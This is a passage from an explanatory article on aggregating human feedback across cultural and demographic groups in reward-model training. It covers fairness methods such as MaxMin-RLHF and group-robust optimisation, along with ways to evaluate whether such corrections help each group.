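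The methods can detect such weak preferences only if raters in all groups are equally careful. If one group has more tired raters, for example, its preferences will look weaker than they are. Gölz and colleagues say that a high average is necessary but not sufficient, because it can hide unfairness.

### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) addresses that unfairness with a method that groups raters by their choices and fits a reward model to each group. At every training step, the method finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the system to raise that group's expected reward.

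They first measured how well a single reward model predicts a minority's choices, using GPT-4 to simulate raters with two sets of tastes. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted one group's choices 70% of the time and the other's 67%. When the second group was ten times as large as the first, accuracy for the first fell to 42%, worse than chance, while accuracy for the second rose to 72%. The table shows how often answers from the tuned systems beat those of the original model for one pair of groups.

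| Training | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model, equal groups | 55.9% | 52.6% |
| Single reward model, ten to one | 56.0% | 45.0% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.8% | 55.6% |

Across three pairs of groups, MaxMin-RLHF did at most about one percentage point worse for the majority than the best single-reward system. A one-point difference means little in a test of only 50 prompts, but the minority gained at least 10 points over the ten-to-one system in all three pairs.

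The low cost may reflect tastes that were easy to reconcile. In a smaller experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones, and a short, positive review satisfies both. The condolence example has no such reply. Switching from Y to Z gives the 30% group 2 more points, but costs the 55% group 3 points and the 15% group 1 point, so the average falls from 6.2 to 5.0. A developer could compromise by maximising

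$$(1-\lambda) \times \text{average value} + \lambda \times \text{value to the worst-off group}$$

Y wins when $\lambda$ is below 0.375, and Z wins when it is above. The formula makes the trade-off explicit, but someone still has to choose $\lambda$.

Developers also can't tell which group is worst off from Bradley–Terry scores alone, because only the differences between scores matter. They first need to fix a common reference point, for instance by measuring each group's gain over the starting model.

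Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, compare groups by training loss instead of reward and give more weight to groups whose choices the system predicts badly. In tests on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, this improved accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gaps between countries. They warn that the method may lower average performance, and it has no significant advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally easy to learn.

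A group can also have a high loss because its members disagree with each other. If they split evenly on every pair, the loss cannot fall below 0.69, however well the system treats them. A group that agrees 90% of the time can reach 0.33. Worst-group training could therefore keep favouring the divided group without helping anyone in it.

Ramesh and colleagues also told the system which country it was answering for, so it could learn different answers for each. The most recent method also tailors its answers to people's groups. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one choice per person, then compared ways of deciding which coffee to serve. They measured each group's distortion, which is how far the result fell short of the best single mixture of coffees for that group. The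 worst group's distortion averaged 1.28 with NLHF, which served everyone the same mixture, and 1.08 when the mixture could depend on a person's groups.

Serving the coffees at random scored 1.12, so it was fairer to the worst-served group than NLHF was. Training one mixture for everyone raised the average but left several groups worse off than random service would have. Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups after seeing some of the data, so the exact figures may not carry over to other groupings. Their method gives a good reason to let replies vary where possible, but does not settle what to do about a shared default.

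A developer can look for replies that divide people even when nobody recorded who the raters were. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness ratings to train reward models that output a range of possible scores for each reply, then judged replies by the low end of the range. With one version of the model, this cut the share of test prompts on which it scored a harmful reply above a safe one from 32% to 13%, without reducing its accuracy on helpfulness. A similar approach could steer a default away from replies that some people love and others hate.

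### Do reactions reveal values?

All these rules assume that people's reactions are worth counting. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) questions the common assumption that a system that satisfies people's preferences also respects their values. People may be misinformed, or may have lowered their expectations to fit their circumstances. Someone used to curt treatment by officials, for example, might be content with a curt chatbot. People also act against their own stated attitudes, and Li cites experiments in which about half of the participants made choices inconsistent with standard models of rational preference. These objections are stronger for smiles and frowns, because people make them before they have time to reflect.

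An emotion includes an appraisal of how something affects what a person cares about, so a wince may reveal a value that the person could not easily put into words. It is also risky to replace people's actual reactions with the preferences they would have if they were rational and well informed. Somebody has to work out what those preferences are, and a company could use the idea to justify overruling its users.

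How much weight emotional reactions deserve seems to depend on the decision. A condolence matters largely for how it makes the recipient feel, so reactions are close to the best evidence of whether one is well written. They are poor evidence about whether a chatbot should explain how to make a poison, because the people reacting are not the potential victims.

### Counting persons or counting groups

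The averages so far weight each person equally, so a large population can win every time. If the 15% group lost every decision about tone, language and humour, its members could fairly complain that the system was not built for them. Giving each group equal weight would protect them, but one member of the 15% group would then count as much as 3.7 members of the 55% group.

The result of weighting groups equally also depends on how the developer divides people into groups. With three equally weighted groups, Y has the highest average (5.67, against 5.0 for Z). If the developer splits the 30% group into three smaller groups with identical tastes, Z wins by 5.0 to 4.6, although nobody's feelings have changed. Worst-group training has a related weakness, because dividing people more finely makes it more likely that some group will be very dissatisfied.

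Political institutions often mix the two principles. Most laws in the Council of the European Union need the support of 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A developer could similarly require a default to be acceptable to most people and to most of the groups named in advance.

### Reactions that perhaps should not count

Suppose a chatbot congratulates a same-sex couple on their wedding as warmly as it would any other couple, and some raters react with disgust. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished people's preferences for themselves from their preferences about how others are treated. He argued that counting the second kind makes a minority's treatment depend on how much others respect it. The economist John Harsanyi defended maximising average utility but excluded preferences based on malice or envy.

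Others are less willing to dismiss disgust. The bioethicist Leon Kass argued in 1997 that revulsion can express wisdom that people can't fully articulate. Even those who reject his conclusions may agree that revulsion at cruelty is useful evidence. Developers also risk excluding whatever offends their own culture. Exclusion can change the result, as in the condolence example, where ignoring the 30% group would change the reply with the highest average from Y to X.

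If a developer does exclude reactions, it should judge them by the reasons behind them rather than the group they came from, and use the same test in every country. But people may hide their reasons or not know them. It is simpler to set some principles before collecting feedback, such as equal courtesy to all users, and let raters choose only among replies that meet them. The developer should publish those principles, because they limit what the majority can change.

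### Deliberation instead of aggregation

People who discuss a disagreement may change their minds or find a reply that nobody had offered. Li suggests moving from pooled individual preferences towards norms that stakeholders work out for a particular use. For example, nurses and doctors may have different priorities but share principles, such as respect for patients' autonomy, that combining their preferences could miss. Li also describes a study of historically disadvantaged groups in the United States, whose discussions produced rules that differed from those of AI developers.

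Deliberation has its own biases. Li warns that it leaves communities to do the work of articulating their values, and that the results may depend on whether a community has the institutions to organise the discussions. Confident speakers may dominate. In cultures where open disagreement seems rude, people may answer less honestly in a meeting than in a private rating.

Using a language model to mediate between people who disagree doesn't remove the need for an aggregation rule. In a 2024 study by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind, a language model helped groups in Britain find common ground on political questions. It drafted several statements, predicted how each participant would rank them, and combined the rankings with a voting rule. Participants generally preferred the resulting statements to those written by human mediators, but another voting rule might sometimes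 have selected a different statement.

Discussion is far too slow for judging thousands of replies. A panel drawn from all the affected groups could decide a few questions that ratings cannot answer, such as how much average value to give up for the worst-off group and which principles should not be put to a vote. Raters could then judge the individual replies.

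## Checking whether the correction worked

After reweighting the raters, fitting per-group models or changing the aggregation rule, a developer still has to find out whether each group is better off. The cheapest checks reuse feedback the developer already has, but the most informative one needs new raters.

### Predicting new people in every group

Before training, the developer sets aside some raters from each group, and afterwards measures how often the reward model correctly predicts their choices. The data has to be split by rater, because a random split of the comparisons puts the same raters in both the training and test data. The model can then score well by learning their individual habits, as in the tests of demographic traits by Orlikowski and colleagues.

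The developer should report accuracy for each group, because a model's overall prediction can be right even when its predictions for every group are wrong. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of the first and 20% of the second prefer an option. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second is wrong about both, but its overall prediction of 50% is correct.

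Even small groups need enough held-out people to give a reliable estimate of accuracy. With 100 raters who make one choice each, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 9 points. If the developer also uses the data to decide which groups to compare, they need another set of people for that decision. Brodkey and colleagues reserved 375 of their coffee drinkers for choosing the groups and ran the analysis on the rest.

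### Leaving out a whole population

A model can accurately predict the responses of new people from countries in its training data and still fail in a new country. To detect this, the developer trains the model on all populations except one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each population. For example, the uncorrected American model of facial expressions failed such a test in Japan.

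Researchers often don't test a model on cultures that were left out of its training data. Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CRISP*, trained a reward model on social norms from 19 cultures and tested it on another team's benchmark, but they kept only the questions about those cultures. Their results don't show how the model would do on other cultures.

The developer should compare the corrected and uncorrected models on the left-out population. Lower accuracy there than in the populations used to fit the correction is not enough reason to reject it, because the uncorrected model may do even worse. If the correction helps the populations it was fitted to but harms the one left out, the developer should not use it for users from countries without raters.

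### Shuffling the group labels

Per-group models have more freedom than a single model, so they can appear to improve by chance. To measure this, the developer reassigns the group labels among raters at random, keeps each rater's choices together, refits the models and records the gain on held-out people. If $b$ out of $m$ shuffles do at least as well as the real labels, the p-value is

$$\frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

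With 199 shuffles, none of which matches the real labels, this is 0.005.

Shuffling also shows what score a model can reach without any useful information, which is not always 50%. *Style over Substance* (2026) predicted people's preferences between descriptions of emotions using only the identities of the AI models that wrote them. This scored 65.5, and shuffling the identities lowered the score to 47.3. A reward model could therefore do fairly well on such data from the writer's identity alone, without learning anything about emotion.

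In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) shuffled demographic profiles to test whether language models that imitate survey respondents rely on a person's own answers or on the demographic label. The models received eight of a real American's earlier answers, plus that person's demographic profile, a random other person's profile, or no profile. With the right profile, the typical model reproduced 41.8% of the real differences between groups in a survey of 1,000 people about economic inequality. It reproduced 22.6% with no profile and 11.6% with someone else's.

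That result is weaker evidence for using profiles than it appears. When Wang and colleagues grouped the answers produced with the wrong profiles by the profile in the prompt, 36% of the real differences reappeared. The models had largely answered as the label suggested. For example, Americans with high incomes were 45 points more likely than those with modest incomes to own shares or similar investments. The models' answers differed by 51 points when grouped by the income in the prompt, but by only 2 when grouped by people's actual incomes.

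A developer can run the same test on a reward model that receives both a group label and a person's earlier choices. If the predictions follow a false label more than they follow the person's choices, the model is stereotyping.

### How consistent the raters are

No model can reliably predict choices that the raters themselves would not repeat. Suppose raters give the same answer to a share $R$ of repeated comparisons, and every answer has the same independent chance of matching the rater's lasting preference. The highest possible accuracy is then

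$$\frac{1+\sqrt{2R-1}}{2}$$

If group A repeats 82% of its answers and group B repeats 68%, the limits are 90% and 80%. A model that predicts 75% of the choices in both groups looks fair, but it is 15 points short of what is possible for A and only 5 points short for B. (If raters remember their first answers, $R$ will be too high and so will the limit.)

A per-group model has a lower maximum accuracy because it gives everyone in a group the same scores. In the exam example, it cannot correctly predict more than 70% of A's choices or 80% of B's, however consistent the raters are.

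Reporting a model's accuracy relative to people's own consistency avoids lowering its score for noise in their answers. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) cites a study that built simulated participants from two-hour interviews. The simulated participants matched the real participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the real participants matched their own answers two weeks later.

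### Asking each group about the finished system

A reward model can pass all these tests and still produce a system that people dislike. Suppose raters in group B like replies best at a liveliness of 4 on a ten-point scale, but the replies they compared ranged only from 1 to 4. They always chose the livelier reply, so a reward model that rewards liveliness predicts every choice correctly. Training then pushes the system towards 10, which is far outside the range they compared and livelier than any of them wanted.

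In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found only a weak link between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the system trained on it. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different systems. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), reward models that agreed on ordinary test data often disagreed about the outputs of a system trained on one of them. Yuan and colleagues trained a small language model with a general-purpose reward model. The language model's score rose from 3.27 to 3.52 out of 5 on their own test of cultural behaviour but fell from 56 to 24 on another team's benchmark.

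The developer therefore needs people from each group to compare replies from the corrected and uncorrected systems without knowing which is which. These people should have taken no part in the training, and the prompts should be a random sample of what users ask. If 60% of a group prefer the corrected system, about 200 people judging one pair each will usually be enough to show it. If only 55% do, the developer needs about 780.

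Evaluators should ask raters which reply they would rather receive. Agarwal and colleagues asked about typical replies instead because they could not easily recruit representative samples, but people can recognise a reply as typical and still dislike it. Another AI model is also a poor substitute for the raters. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports a correlation of only about 0.3 between reward models' scores and human ratings of personalised replies, and recommends that the user who receives the reply ideally be the one to judge it.

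### Cultural tests that measure their own format

Developers often skip the raters, give the system a survey about values, and see which country's answers are closest to its own. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five leading models of the time and found that the result depends heavily on how the questions are asked. They gave the models 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered, then reversed the order of the options or asked for a number instead of the full answer. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

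The answer options a model is given can even create a finding. Earlier research had concluded that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above those in others. Khan and colleagues got a similar ranking when the model had to favour one of two countries, but when they added a neutral option, it chose "no preference" every time. The forced answers may still reveal a tendency that matters when a system has to choose, but they don't support the claim that the model holds a stable ranking of human lives.

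Prompting the models to answer as people from a particular country also worked badly. The models' answers differed from the human answers 6.1 times as much as the countries' answers differed from each other. An optimised prompt reduced this to 1.9 times. A developer would have got a better estimate of Nigerians' answers from Germans than from the models. Part of the gap may come from the comparison itself, because a country's average answer tends to lie near the middle of the scale, while a model picks a single option.

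That tendency towards the middle causes another error. According to *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), models gave nearly the same middling profile for every country. A model that answers 50 for every country appears accurate for one whose true score is 52 and inaccurate for one at 90, although its answers use no information about either. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers commit to their method before seeing results, as many psychologists do. A developer should also repeat the test in several formats and accept only conclusions that hold in all of them.

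### Simulated groups that are too alike or too different

Language models can play members of each group and rate the new system at almost no cost, but they misjudge how much groups differ. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared ratings from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies, who judged how acceptable 150 everyday situations were, with estimates from four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models' estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the real averages did. The correlation between estimated and real differences was only 0.23 to 0.33, although the models did better on kissing and flirting. Asking in the local language helped a little.

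Increasing the spread of the models' estimates would not make them more accurate. If estimates correlate with the truth at $r$, their squared error is smallest when their standard deviation is $r$ times that of the truth. The correlations here were around 0.3, so the estimates if anything already varied too much. The models lacked information about the societies, and rescaling the estimates does not add any.

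Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measured both *flattening*, where simulated countries are too alike, and *caricature*, where they are too different. Let $p_{c,q}$ be the distribution of country $c$'s answers to question $q$, and $\bar{p}_q$ the average distribution across countries. Their measure of how much the countries differ is

$$\text{CD} = \frac{1}{|Q||C|}\sum_{q}\sum_{c} D_{JS}(p_{c,q} \,\|\, \bar{p}_q)$$

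where $|Q|$ and $|C|$ are the numbers of questions and countries, and $D_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. They divided the simulated value by the human one, so 100% means that the simulation preserved the amount of difference.

They simulated 300 people per country with four models, using six questions on values and a personality test. When the prompt gave only a country, the measure of differences between countries was 184–501% of its real value. When the prompt described an invented person in detail, it was 14–59%. These percentages exaggerate the distortion because the measure grows roughly with the square of the distance between countries. The distances themselves were about 1.4 to 2.2 times their real size with the short prompt, and about 40% to 75% of their real size with the detailed one.

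The detailed method usually came closest to each country's real answers on standard measures of fit, so a developer who checked only the fit would have picked the method that flattened the differences between countries most. That method drew people's traits from the same list for every country, which probably explains some of the flattening. Even 100% would not prove that a simulation is right, because two countries could have swapped places.

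Disagreement within countries can disappear too. Ziaei tested 16 models on World Values Survey answers from 12 countries. The most accurate model, which had been tuned on the survey, predicted 57.9% of the answers, but its predictions had only half the spread of the human answers. For Nigeria, they had 11%. Always giving each country's most common answer would have scored 63.2% with no spread, so a simulation can score higher on accuracy by leaving out minority answers.

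Simulations can also produce false effects. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites research in which 68–83% of effects that were absent in human data became statistically significant in synthetic data. Simulated raters may help a developer find bugs in a questionnaire, but the developer should not use them to decide whether a correction worked.

### What reward-model benchmarks measure

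A benchmark can at least eliminate weak reward models before the developer pays for training. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark covering ten cultures in which a reward model must pick the one appropriate answer out of four. Guessing would score 25%, and the best model scored 76.5%. Questions about values were the hardest. Rewording or a change of language affected the weaker models more than a change in the cultural content did. In a test with 17 reward models, CARB scores predicted the cultural performance of the trained systems much better than scores on a translated general benchmark did.

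The 2026 results are less encouraging. Yuan and colleagues had reward models pick the best of 8 or 16 answers to questions about social situations. On another team's benchmark, all seven general-purpose reward models did slightly worse than random selection, scoring 54.5 to 56.7 against 56.9. Yuan and colleagues' own model, trained on cultural norms, scored 60.2, although five of the seven were larger than it.

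Both benchmarks mostly test whether a reward model knows a culture's conventions. The right answers in CARB came from reference material matched to each culture, and an AI model produced the scores used for Yuan and colleagues' training data. Neither shows which reply people in that culture prefer. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) comes closer because it uses data from PRISM and an international opinion survey and evaluates each subgroup separately. Its method improved reward models for minorities by up to 7 points across seven countries.

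Reward models also make many errors on benchmarks of individual taste. The best of 24 reward models in *RMGAP* (2026) chose correctly between two replies 70% of the time, and found the best of several 49% of the time. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a top accuracy of 75.9%, but the reward models normally did not see the user's profile. Human checkers also found the rejected replies somewhat less helpful in general, so some of that accuracy probably comes from choosing the more helpful reply, without regard to the user's taste.

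### When to stop correcting

The more corrections a developer tests on the same held-out raters, the more likely it is that one will pass by luck. If ten useless corrections each have a 5% chance of passing, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. The developer should set a limit on the number of attempts before testing begins, and reserve a separate set of raters for a single final test.

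The developer needs new data when two defensible corrections lead to different winners, or when a group has so few raters that the margin of error includes both results. Refitting the model with half of a group's raters helps show what kind of data to collect. If accuracy is clearly higher with all of them, more raters should help. If accuracy is the same, and well below the limit set by the raters' own consistency, the developer needs to show raters different replies or ask them better questions.

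| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| High accuracy for a group whose members dislike the outputs | Training went beyond the replies they compared, or they chose what seemed proper | Collect private choices between the system's current replies |
| Good overall accuracy, poor accuracy for one group | Too few raters from that group, or inconsistent answers | Check the group's consistency, then recruit more of its members |
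| Good predictions for known raters, poor ones for new raters | The model learned individual habits | Recruit more people and ask each one less |
| Shuffled labels do as well as real ones | The groups do not match the disagreement | Drop the per-group models and look for groups in the choices |
| Failure in a left-out population | Different tastes or ways of answering | Recruit there before using the correction |
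| The result changes with the format of the question | The test measures its own wording | Fix several formats in advance and compare them |
| Simulated groups are nearly identical or stereotyped | The simulator knows little about them | Use real raters |
| Raters often contradict themselves | Tiredness, an unclear question or no real preference | Interview raters and fix the task before collecting more |
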